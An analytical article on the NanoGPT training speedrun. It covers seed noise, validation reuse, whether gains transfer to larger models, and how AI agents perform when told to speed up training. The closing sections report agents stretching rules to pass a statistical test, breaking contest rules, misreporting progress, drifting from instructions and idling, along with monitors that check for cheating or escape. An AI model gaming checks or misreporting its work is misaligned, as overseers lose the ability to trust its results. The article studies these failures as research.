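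The contest accepted the baseline code at 3,250 steps, but the same code needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter rule. The extra 40 steps, about 1.2 per cent, come entirely from the change of test, so step counts obtained under different rules are not quite comparable. Prime Intellect measures its agents against a human record claim of 2,600 steps submitted to the contest. If that code would also need more steps under the stricter rule, the comparison makes the agents look slightly worse than they are.

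### Shared seeds and fresh seeds

A developer can sometimes reduce noise without extra runs by training both versions of the code on the same seed. If both get the same initial weights and the same order of text, some of their luck is shared and cancels in the comparison. When the losses of the two versions have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the variance of their difference is

2σ² · (1 − ρ)

where σ is the seed noise. With ρ = 0.8, for example, the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs falls from 0.0020 to 0.0009 nats. Reaching the same precision with unrelated seeds would take five times as many runs.

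Whether the correlation is high enough depends on the change. Prime Intellect reports that two runs with the same code and seed still end with different losses, because GPUs don't perform every calculation in the same order. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so comparing runs that share a seed can reveal differences that an ordinary comparison would miss with the same compute.

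A single source of randomness can produce nearly all of the seed noise. When *Pre-training under infinite compute* varied only the initial weights, the standard deviation was 0.0076 nats. Varying only the order of the data gave 0.0072, and varying both gave 0.0082. Each figure comes from just five models, so the differences between them mean little, but each source alone seems to produce a substantial part of the noise. A change to the model's shape will usually change its initial weights even when the seed is the same, so sharing a seed may lose much of its benefit. Developers can check by running both versions on several shared seeds and calculating the correlation between their losses.

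Shared seeds also don't remove the optimiser's curse, because a search that tests 20 variants on one seed will favour variants that happen to suit that seed. To get an unbiased estimate for the winner, the developer has to train it again on fresh seeds and discard the score used to select it. Running 20 variants once each and then the winner eight more times takes 28 runs, or about 37 minutes, while running all 20 variants eight times takes over three and a half hours. The shorter method will choose the wrong variant more often, but its estimate for the chosen variant is still unbiased. The old code needs fresh runs too if its own score came from an earlier selection.

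vineeth98 uses fresh seeds for every record in the LoRA contest and allows only one verification of each version of the code. Otherwise a contestant could keep asking for new runs until a lucky set came back.

### One validation set, many trials

Fresh seeds don't protect against luck in the choice of validation text. Every speedrun entry is scored on the same 10,485,760 tokens of FineWeb. If a change happens to suit those passages better than other text, it will do so on every seed. The number of trials is now very large. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks.

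In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed that repeatedly testing on the same held-out data, and using each result to decide what to try next, can easily lead to overfitting. They also gave a method that prevents it. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), an analyst could in principle overfit substantially with relatively few queries to the test set.

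In practice, the harm has been much smaller. Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that the field had reused for years. As *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) recounts, models generally scored lower on the new sets, but overfitting from repeated use was "limited to non-existent". Models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one.

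Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested such reuse by training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each type of model, they drew 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and chose the best combination once by its score on a validation set and once by its score on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data. Choosing on the test set always inflated the average score, but in 35 of 40 cases by less than one standard deviation of the ordinary variation between runs. On each benchmark, the same type of model came first either way. But when only one competitor had tuned on the test set, the inflation changed the rank of 18 of the 40 models.

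Similarity between models probably explains part of this. Passages that are hard for a model trained with one version of the speedrun code are mostly hard for a model trained with another, so comparing their losses largely cancels the effect of which passages the validation text happens to contain. Suppose that the two models' losses on a single token typically differ by 0.3 nats, independently of other tokens. The error in the average difference is then 0.3/√10,485,760 ≈ 0.0001 nats, far below the seed noise. Even the best of 10,000 worthless changes would gain only about 0.0004 nats by happening to suit the validation text. The 0.3 is only a guess, and real errors are probably larger because tokens in the same document are not independent.

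The experiments by Fregonara and colleagues are also limited by their random search, which doesn't use one result to choose the next trial. They note that adaptive methods could overfit more. An automated agent that builds each change on the last accepted one is adaptive, so small errors might accumulate over hundreds of accepted changes.

Hu and Tang checked for this by scoring the starting version and a late version of each loop on 64 questions not used in selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gains and cut the typical error from 15.5 percentage points to 5.7. A similar check would take little compute in the speedrun. One would retrain an old record and the current one, then score both on FineWeb text that no contestant had used. If the difference between their losses were about the same on this text as on the validation set, repeated use of the validation set would have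 done little harm.

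## Do gains found in short, small runs hold in longer and larger ones?

A speedup that holds on fresh seeds and fresh text has still only been shown for a small model that trains for a minute or two. Most developers want cheaper training for large models, but they experiment on small ones because a full-size run costs too much to repeat hundreds of times. Short runs of small models are therefore a second proxy, for longer runs of larger models. This proxy can fail in the extremal way that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, because a gain may not hold beyond the model sizes and run lengths people have tested.

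A loss limit doesn't rule out changes that help short runs but harm longer ones. Suppose loss follows the power law E + k · D^(−β), where D is the amount of training data and E is the part of the loss that more data can't remove. A change to the code lowers k by 5 per cent but raises E by 0.01 nats. In a run where more data could still remove 0.5 nats, the change lowers the loss by 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.015 nats. In a run about 26 times as long (about 35 minutes, if the first took 80 seconds), the removable part has shrunk to 0.2 nats with β = 0.28, and the change gains nothing. In still longer runs, it raises the loss.

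### What a short run favours

Some training optimisers keep slow running averages, which a short run gives them no time to build up. AdEMAMix, for example, averages past gradients. (A gradient g records how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight.) At each step it updates the average m:

m ← β₃ · m + (1 − β₃) · g

With β₃ at about 0.9999 and m starting at zero, the gradients from N steps have a combined weight of 1 − β₃^N. That is 14 per cent after 1,500 steps, with the rest still on the initial zero, and over 99 per cent after 50,000. Rescaling m would correct its size in the 1,500-step run, but the first gradient would still count 86 per cent as much as the latest one, although the model has changed a great deal in between.

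djdumpling, who wrote the May 2026 team's account of its record, gives this as the reason why AdEMAMix and three other optimisers with slow internal state failed in the speedrun, and suggests that they might do better on the track for the larger model. The team's first versions of at least two of the four had bugs, so the failures are weak evidence about the methods themselves. But AdEMAMix has done well elsewhere. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, discuss a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues in which it beat Muon. They put most of that result down to small batches, whose noisy gradients benefit from averaging.

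Short runs also make changes that add a fixed amount of time look worse than they would in longer runs. The May 2026 team tried training on short sequences first and lengthening them in stages, which should have saved about 3 seconds of an 80-second run. But each change of length made the software recompile the model, and the recompiling took longer than that. In a one-hour run, the same proportional saving would be more than two minutes, and the recompiling would hardly matter.

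Contestants have also tuned their settings around the old method, which puts a new one at a disadvantage. According to djdumpling, the last 200 steps almost entirely determine whether a run gets its loss under 3.28, and contestants have adjusted the learning rate over those steps by hand. Every other learning-rate schedule the team tried left the loss unchanged or made it worse, possibly because nobody had tuned the new schedules. A contest at one size can produce a very good combination of settings without showing whether any of them would suit another size.

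### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that has an AI agent do this kind of search. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and scores the model, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model, optimisers and training loop, all of which the agent may change. The third contains plain-language instructions written by a person. Each run trains for five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation, and the agent keeps an edit if the score improves.

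The score is validation bits per byte:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens prevents a model from improving its score merely by splitting the text into shorter, easier tokens.

Because the time is fixed and the loss is the score, this search can't buy speed with an unmeasured loss. It can still favour changes that suit only a five-minute run. With a fixed time, a faster method that learns slightly less from each token can win because it gets through more text. The time limit also favours a particular size of model. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a GPU that performs C operations per second for T seconds can train a model with N parameters on

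D = C · T / (6N)

tokens. Doubling the model halves the text it sees. A common rule of thumb, known as the Chinchilla ratio, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Setting D = 20N gives

N = √(C · T / 120)

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a five-minute run suits a model of about 32 million parameters, and a run 100 times as long suits one ten times as large. An agent that starts with a model too big for a five-minute run has good reason to shrink it, but the same cut would be a mistake in a much longer run.

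Later experiments found gains of this kind. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents working on the autoresearch task kept seven improvements from about 75 trials. Some fitted more training steps into the 300 seconds, while others gave the model more parameters or improved the updates. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents had 90 minutes per run and raised a 12-layer model's score from 0.1618 to 0.2244. They did this partly by training on more tokens in the same time and partly by replacing a mix of short and long attention windows with only long ones, which let every layer use a fast attention routine on their GPU. That change might slow training on a GPU that handles short windows well.

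Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that when Karpathy applied his agent's 20 helpful changes to a larger model, together they shortened its training by 11 per cent. The agent had found them by running about 700 experiments in two days. The details are in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy's notes on a contest to beat the largest GPT-2 (1.6 billion parameters) on a combined score over 22 tests. The contest ranks runs by training time on eight H100s.

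| Date (2026) | Layers | Main change | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 24 | Starting point | 3.04 |
| 2 February | 26 | 8-bit arithmetic | 2.91 |
| 5 February | 26 | Batch size doubled | 2.76 |
| 3 March | 24 | New training data | 2.02 |
| 9 March | 24 | The agent's changes | 1.80 |

The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and its changes carried over to a 24-layer one. In his notes, Karpathy attributes the changes to a private version of autoresearch, which may not have used the public version's five-minute limit. Doing 700 five-minute runs one after another would take 58 hours, so the private version must have done some runs in parallel or made them shorter.

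The improvement doesn't seem to have reduced quality. Karpathy cut the training text from 9.5 to 8.7 tokens per parameter, or by 8.4 per cent. If the model stayed the same size, each token also took about 3 per cent less time. Validation loss ended at 0.71808 bits per byte, very slightly below the previous record's 0.71854. The combined test score averaged 0.2690 over five runs, higher than in any of the previous record's seven runs. Karpathy could have shortened the run further and still beaten GPT-2 on that score, but chose to keep the validation loss below its old level.

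This is good evidence that the 20 changes help as a group, but it doesn't show how many of them help individually. An 11 per cent saving averages about 0.6 per cent per change, so several could be useless or harmful at 24 layers without anyone noticing. The notes also don't include the time saved at 12 layers, so we can't tell whether the gain shrank with the larger model.

One setting from the same project did not transfer to a larger model. Karpathy had chosen a batch of half a million tokens for the 12-layer model, but in later experiments a 26-layer model did better with a million. Doubling the batch and slightly reducing the amount of text cut the training time by 5 per cent. Karpathy then replaced the fixed batch size with a formula based on the number of layers. Changes to the project are expected to work at every depth, so its code probably contains fewer tricks specific to one model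 size than the speedrun's code does.

At least one further gain followed. RepoPilot, an automatically generated summary of the code, lists a record of 1.65 hours on 14 March and describes the last two entries as "autoresearch". Kahn also mentions that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, let the program run overnight on company data and reported a 19 per cent improvement after 37 experiments. That figure apparently describes the model the agent was tuning, so it isn't evidence of transfer. Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to have agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This would test for transfer at each stage, but ideas dropped after a small run would not be tried in a larger one.

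### Fixed data and free time

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a contest that limits training data. Contestants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and aim for the lowest validation loss. One track sets almost no limit on computing time, and others allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight H100s. Q Labs argues that a contest on speed "filters out an entire class of algorithms that yield learning gains", although it acknowledges that the speedrun has also led to better use of data.

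The starting model has 2.7 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as the speedrun's, and trains repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, which a model this large can easily memorise. To discourage memorisation, Q Labs randomly switches off parts of the model during training (dropout) and shrinks its weights towards zero at each step (weight decay) about 16 times as strongly as usual. Without strong regularisation of this kind, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did better than the larger one.

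On the one-hour track, the loss fell from 3.402 in February 2026 to 3.195 in April. The winning changes included running some layers several times, reshuffling the text and averaging the weights from different points in training. On the unlimited track, the loss reached 3.001, mainly by training many models and averaging their predictions. That record used over 270 times as much GPU time as the one-hour record, and a developer deploying the result would have to run every model for each prediction. Slowrun rewards learning from scarce data, but its score, like the speedrun's, doesn't count the compute needed to run the trained model.

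Weight averaging helped in Slowrun but not in the speedrun, where the May 2026 team tried two forms of it. In Slowrun's 15-minute track, one form lowered the loss from 3.365 to 3.353, and another lowered it further, to 3.345. The longer training may explain the difference, but Slowrun also repeats its data, and these records aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Other methods did well in both contests. When Q Labs compared several optimisers for its starting model, Muon beat AdamW. The speedrun had also adopted direct connections from early layers to late ones, an idea from an image model called U-Net. In Slowrun these connections lowered the loss by 0.015 nats in a 300-million-parameter model and by 0.021 nats in the 2.7-billion-parameter one. So at least one architectural change that helped a small model in a short run also helped a much larger one that made many passes over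 its data.

### How the gain from a training optimiser changes with size

Wen, Hall and colleagues made the most careful test of whether such gains hold in longer and larger runs. They compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters, using between one and eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and then tested a few of the optimisers at 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, they varied one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats. This tuning would have taken too much compute at 1.2 billion parameters, so they predicted the best settings from the smaller models.

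They measured speed in tokens. If a new optimiser reaches some loss after D_new tokens, and a curve fitted to AdamW's results shows that AdamW needs D_AdamW tokens to reach the same loss, then

speed-up = D_AdamW / D_new

The best optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, they also brought no improvement on other tasks. The models trained on the most text averaged 67.15 per cent on ten benchmarks with AdamW and 66.98 per cent with Muon. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

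These figures don't include the extra time Muon takes for each step. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an efficient implementation can keep the extra time below 10 per cent. But a step that takes 10 per cent longer would cancel a 1.1-fold advantage in tokens.

The ranking also changed with the amount of training text. Muon was the best at up to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but two related optimisers, SOAP and Kron, overtook it at eight times. The speedrun in early 2025 used about 6 tokens per parameter, well below the Chinchilla ratio. A different optimiser might have won a contest with much longer runs.

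Part of the apparent shrinkage comes from weak comparisons in earlier work. Many papers had claimed that a new optimiser was twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues showed that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe makes AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A gain over an untuned baseline can therefore disappear once someone tunes the baseline, even at the same model size.

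*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2023), a study of supposedly faster training methods on two older types of language model, BERT and T5, had reached a similar conclusion. According to Wen and colleagues, it found that AdamW stayed competitive when properly tuned, and that the ranking of optimisers could flip as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. Wen and colleagues saw the same flips. A search that stops runs early to save time will therefore sometimes keep the wrong method, even if it uses the developer's final model and data.

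Researchers still dispute whether Muon's advantage shrinks with model size. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that it shrinks only if researchers adjust the settings wrongly for larger models. They tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model, then used formulas to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With these formulas, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much computation as Muon at every size. With a rule that works well for AdamW, that ratio fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters.

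Small errors in the settings matter this much because the loss changes very slowly with computation. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40 per cent in computation (0.02/0.05). Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters and found that they gave a loss within 0.003 nats of that from the best settings. But they checked only AdamW, so Muon's settings could have been worse.

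A later study by some of the same researchers gives partial support to this explanation. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again found that ordinary Muon saved only about 10 per cent at 1.2 billion parameters. They then added Hyperball, a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix W and of each update u constant:

W ← R · n(W − η · R · n(u))

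Here n scales a matrix to size one, R is the matrix's initial size and η is the learning rate. With this rule, Muon's advantage was 20 to 30 per cent and grew with the length of training. Hyperball may not be the only way to get this result, because *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduces the behaviour of a Hyperball optimiser just by changing Muon's learning-rate schedule. Both results suggest that ordinary Muon's advantage had been shrinking because of how its step size changed during training.

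Wen, Dang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, close to the size and Chinchilla ratio at which the earlier study had predicted that Muon would fall behind. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 nats below AdamW's. The researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result gives no sign that the advantage disappears at this size.

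Short runs can make good methods look unhelpful, as well as making bad ones look good. The speedrun, for example, would probably have missed Hyperball's value for Muon. In the version of the contest that counts steps, tuned Muon and Muon with Hyperball both took 3,325 steps. The mean loss was only 0.0008 nats lower with Hyperball, which is about the size of the noise. These results would give no reason to keep Hyperball in an outer search that keeps only faster runs, yet it turned out to matter a good deal in larger models.

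### Muon in very large models

Muon is the best-known method to come out of the speedrun, and it has since been used to train models far larger than the ones contestants tested it on. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used it first, and DeepSeek now lists it among the main features of its V4 model, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. Developers would be unlikely to risk such expensive runs on a method they expected to do worse than AdamW. But their choice doesn't show how much Muon saves, because measuring that requires a second run with AdamW.

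In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia compared Muon with AdamW on a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. The models use only 3 billion and 8 billion of their parameters, respectively, for any one token. With the usual batch of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on the smaller model. On the larger model, Muon finished with a lower loss even with batches twice as large and therefore far fewer steps.

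| Model and optimiser | Batch (million tokens) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding | Maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, AdamW | 25 | 73.4 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| 30B, Muon | 25 | 73.7 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 30B, Muon | 50 | 74.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| 30B, Muon | 75 | 74.0 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 72B, AdamW | 25 | 74.6 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| 72B, Muon | 50 | 74.9 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

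Muon's test scores, in per cent, are better overall, but the 72-billion-parameter model trained with it did much better at coding and worse at maths. Each row comes from one training run, so differences of a point or so mean little. Muon's clearest advantage is that it tolerates large batches, whereas AdamW's results get worse as batches grow. This is valuable to a company with thousands of GPUs, because larger batches let it use more of them at once.

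The version of Muon that works at this size differs slightly from the speedrun's. Muon replaces each update with a nearby matrix that changes the weights about equally strongly in every direction, and it finds this matrix by repeating a short calculation. Khona and colleagues repeated it 16 times instead of the standard 5. They also rescaled the updates to match AdamW's and dropped one form of momentum. The extra repetitions may not all be necessary. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), which tracked models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, concludes that the standard version's approximation should stay accurate enough for most layers at much larger sizes.

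Muon's advantage in time also depends on the batch. For a weight matrix whose shorter side is w, one repetition takes at most about 6w operations per weight, while training on a batch of B tokens takes about 6B. With j repetitions, Muon therefore adds at most a fraction

j · w / B

to the arithmetic for that matrix. For a width of 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, a batch of 524,288 tokens and 5 repetitions, this is 0.7 per cent. With a batch of only 4,096 tokens and a width of 384, it is 47 per cent.

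The last figures come from *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models of 18 and 34 million parameters. Averaged over the course of training, Muon's loss was 3 to 4 per cent lower than AdamW's for the same amount of data. But AdamW's was 3 to 7 per cent lower for the same amount of time, because Muon processed fewer than half as many tokens per second. Muon's extra arithmetic can't explain all of that slowdown, and the rest may be due to the reference code, which ran on a single GPU. Akhtar and colleagues stress that the result reflects tiny batches and unoptimised code more than Muon's performance in large models.

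A gain in sample efficiency can carry over to a larger model even when the gain in time does not. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached the intermediate loss levels in less time. Diffusion models produce their output by gradually removing noise and are not ordinary language models. The speedrun measures only the combined effect of sample efficiency and time per step, for one model on one kind of machine.

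### Tricks for one scale, or lasting methods?

Muon is one record among dozens, and a developer may want to know whether the rest of the speedrun's code is worth copying. The contest's second track, for a model of about 350 million parameters, offers some evidence. Hans Gundlach's 2026 analysis of the records found that the improvements on the two tracks were very similar in size, though slightly larger for the small model. Training curves from the code scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters show the same pattern.

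This is encouraging, but it applies to the recipe as a whole. Contestants brought most of the small track's improvements to the larger one in essentially a single step, so the records don't show which improvements helped there. The larger model is also less than three times the size of the small one. The 1.5-billion-parameter version is a stronger test because it is about 12 times the size of the small model, but it also tests the changes together.

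However, Gundlach also found that the speedrun's rate of progress would imply a 6.8-fold gain in efficiency from 2019 to 2023, whereas separate experiments on individual methods gave a 2.9-fold gain. He suspects that some speedrun methods don't scale and that contestants have over-optimised for the benchmark, but he also thinks the experiments probably missed some real innovations. The gap is therefore weak evidence that some methods work at only one size.

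The case for such tricks is stronger for particular settings. Karpathy had to change the batch size for larger models, and contestants removed the 8-bit output layer from the larger track. Coarse arithmetic can still work in larger models, though. Karpathy's record of 2 February used 8-bit arithmetic in nearly all of a 26-layer model's linear layers. According to the notes in nanochat, each step was of slightly lower quality, but the extra speed more than made up for it. That record also changed the number of layers, so its 4 per cent saving can't be attributed to 8-bit arithmetic alone. Trading loss for speed worked in this run of almost three hours, but someone had to check that it did.

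Other speedrun methods besides Muon may also last. Many early speedrun records imported ideas from research on larger models, such as a newer way of encoding token positions, in a stage METR describes as catching up with the frontier. There is little doubt that these ideas transfer to larger models, because many of them came from there. The doubt is mainly about ideas that contestants invented or tuned during the contest, which account for a smaller part of the total speed-up. METR expects a speedrun invention to transfer if its benefits grow with scale, as it thinks Muon's may, but not if it helps only small models.

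Both readings are partly right, because a speedrun record usually combines a method with settings tuned for the speedrun, and the method may be useful at many sizes even when the settings are not. Muon spread to large models only after researchers had worked out how to change its step size, weight decay and internal approximation, and the disagreement over whether it saves 10 or 30 per cent is largely about those settings. A team that copied the speedrun's settings into a large model could easily conclude that Muon doesn't scale. When an outer search changes hundreds of settings at one size, its score can improve because the method is better or because the settings fit that size better, and the score alone doesn't show which. Training the old and new code at two or three sizes, with the settings adjusted for each, would begin to separate the two effects.

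## What do AI agents do when told to make training faster?

An AI agent that searches for faster training code often finds improvements that save time without making the model worse. But it can also improve its score in ways that a developer may not want. It can speed up training by letting the model learn less, for example by shrinking a layer. It can follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, for example by repeating a noisy test until the result passes. Or it can tamper with the measurement, so that the reported time or loss is wrong.

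Protected measurements can prevent tampering, and tighter rules can prevent rule-stretching. Neither prevents an agent from accepting too much extra loss for a speedup, because the time and loss are both reported correctly. An agent may also make this trade without knowing it, since a small rise in loss is hard to distinguish from the variation between random seeds.

### The first benchmarks

An early test comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR released in 2024. In one task, the agent must make a fine-tuning script faster without changing the script's behaviour. This rules out every trade of loss for time, even good ones, so the task tests engineering skill more than judgement about trades. Across RE-Bench, agents outperformed people on small budgets and fell behind on large ones, according to METR (2026).

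The speedrun's history soon provided more tasks. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, built 19 tasks from pairs of consecutive records. The agent starts with the code of the older record and tries to match the newer one. Its score is the fraction of the human speed-up that it recovers:

score = (t₀ − t) / (t₀ − t₁)

where t₀ and t₁ are the times of the older and newer records, and t is the time the agent's code takes to reach a loss of 3.28. A run that ends sooner but never reaches 3.28 has no value of t, so the formula gives it no credit for speed. Using up a loss margin costs nothing, as in the speedrun itself.

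The loss check relies on what the training script itself prints. A language model extracts the time and loss from that output. The prompt forbids the agent from changing the validation data or the printing commands, and warns that doing so invalidates the run. Later tests depend less on the agent following the rules.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five search methods and six levels of hints, running every combination three times on each task, for a total of 6,840 searches. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20 per cent of the human speed-up on average. With three descriptions of the human change, including pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 46 per cent at best. When it had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third.

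These models are now old, and the failures mostly concern programming ability. The study also can't show how often the agents gained speed by making the loss worse, because it sorts their programs only into those that crashed, those that ran faster than the previous version and those that didn't. It doesn't separately count faster programs that missed the loss limit.

### A score that multiplies time by loss

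In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) used an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly edits earlier programs and the search keeps the best ones for further editing. They count separately the programs that crash, those whose loss is too high and those that meet the loss limit. To protect the loss measurement, the test environment supplies its own loss function and fixes the training and validation text. This also prevents the agent from inventing a better training loss, a drawback that Jin and colleagues accept.

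Inside the search, however, a different quantity decides which programs rank highest:

score = (average time per step) × (final validation loss)

A lower score is better, and for small changes a program's score falls whenever the percentage of time saved per step exceeds the percentage added to the loss. At a loss of 3.28, a step that is 1 per cent quicker can offset a rise of 0.033 nats. In the May 2026 speedrun code, 1 per cent of the run time corresponded to only about 0.0018 nats. That figure was probably somewhat different for the older code that Jin and colleagues used, but hardly by a factor of 18.

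Suppose a change makes each step 2 per cent quicker and raises the loss from 3.28 to 3.31. The score falls by about 1 per cent, so the changed program ranks higher although it misses the loss limit by 0.03 nats. The final check would stop it from counting as a record, but the search could still use it as a template for further programs. Adding steps to a run also improves the score, because it lowers the loss without changing the average time per step, even though the whole run takes longer.

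The search still produced a faster run. It used OpenAI's o3 to try about 900 programs, and the best took 172.68 seconds with a reported loss of 3.280, compared with 175.2 seconds and a loss of 3.2797 for the human record. The main change was to store the weight matrices that Muon updates in the less precise bfloat16 format. This does trade loss for speed, and the trade appears to be worthwhile. If 1 per cent of the run time was worth as much loss as in May 2026, saving 2.5 seconds would justify a rise of about 0.0026 nats, and the reported rise is 0.0003.

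But that conclusion depends on losses reported without standard deviations. Two single runs of the same speedrun code typically differ by about 0.002 nats, and the best result from 900 programs was probably partly luck. Shorter searches with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reached times between 173.28 and 174.78 seconds, which suggests that any competent search could have found some speed-up.

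### Ten thousand runs for fewer steps

Prime Intellect's experiments measure training speed in steps rather than seconds, so agents have no reason to trade loss for time. They can still trade loss for steps or interpret the rules loosely, and the published records show in unusual detail how they search for improvements.

In its May 2026 experiment, Prime Intellect ran two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours over four stages. In the first stage, the agents worked separately and then exchanged their best ideas. In the second, every idea had to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The last two stages let them combine known methods again.

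| Stage | Claude Code (steps) | Codex (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| First, before exchanging ideas | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| First, after exchanging ideas | – | 3,205 |
| Third | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Fourth | 2,930 | 2,950 |

The agents depended heavily on human work. Both final versions used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had published while the experiment was running. Claude Code found it only because the researchers had to restart the agent, which then downloaded the latest proposals.

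Both agents kept adding parts to the training optimiser, and only about 5 per cent of the runs tested removing any. When the researchers arranged one thorough round of removals and retuning, Claude Code's record improved by about 20 steps, because some parts had been making training worse. The scoring may have encouraged the agents to keep adding parts, since it doesn't penalise useless ones that slow each step.

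Codex also stopped some trial runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of training optimisers can change as the learning rate falls, so Codex may have rejected good methods and kept worse ones. Both agents sometimes tested a new optimiser without first adjusting its learning rate, which could also lead them to reject good methods. These are research mistakes, and there is no sign that the agents made them to gain an unearned score.

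The agents' use of long schedules is closer to a deliberate trade of loss for steps than to rule-stretching. In Claude Code's final version, the learning rate follows a schedule written for 3,050 steps, but the loss reaches the limit at about 2,920, so the run can stop there. Finishing the schedule would presumably have lowered the loss further, so the agent accepted a higher loss to save steps. The contest rewards this, and Prime Intellect mentions no rule against it.

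The agents also drifted from their instructions. They were told to keep improving on every new record, but they treated beating 3,500 steps as the whole task until the researchers corrected them. Claude Code then repeatedly declared that it had run out of ideas, and it sat idle for about 22 hours of the first stage. This kind of drift makes the search weaker than expected for its compute budget but doesn't inflate a score, and a developer would notice it only by comparing the agent's work with the instructions.

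Agents' progress reports could also be wrong. A monitoring agent reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had a valid one at 2,949. The researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because the agents were breaking the speedrun's rules. Prime Intellect doesn't describe the violations or say how many there were, so readers can't tell which ones stretched the rules and which were tampering.

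### A stricter contest with 18 models

By August 2026, Prime Intellect had introduced an eight-run test with a threshold of 3.27859. Some earlier agents had stretched the rules by choosing how many runs to count so that they passed the statistical test. Every run was genuine, but this choice made the test unreliable. Under the new rules, a script that the agent can't edit decides whether a result passes, and a log keeps the exact code and every loss.

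Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs with 18 models, each on a machine with eight H200s and no internet access. Claude Fable 5 came closest to the human claim of 2,600 steps, reaching 2,726 after 8.7 days and closing 82 per cent of the gap from the 3,290-step baseline. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 and Kimi K3 reached 2,930, but their order means little because separate runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

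In August, GPT-5.5 cut the step count only to 3,234, although Codex had cut it to 2,950 with the same model in May. The August run lasted 1.1 days and the test was stricter, which explains part of the difference. But in May, Codex could also read other contestants' proposals and Claude Code's results. This fits Prime Intellect's view that the agents in the first experiment needed human records to keep improving.

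A separate language model checked every run for cheating each hour. In hundreds of reports, it found no cheating and no escape from the restricted environment. The researchers then stopped running it and checked for cheating themselves when they reviewed results. This is encouraging evidence about tampering under strict rules, but it does not show what the same models would do under looser rules, because Prime Intellect had designed the environment to remove the opportunities that earlier agents had used to cheat.

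The strongest models also searched more carefully than the agents in May. After each addition, they retested the existing parts and dropped those that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record because a new one had made them useless. Claude Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single seed, or attributed a crash to the idea when their own code had caused it.

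Prime Intellect had also given the agents an estimate of the seed noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

### Agents on the wall-clock speedrun

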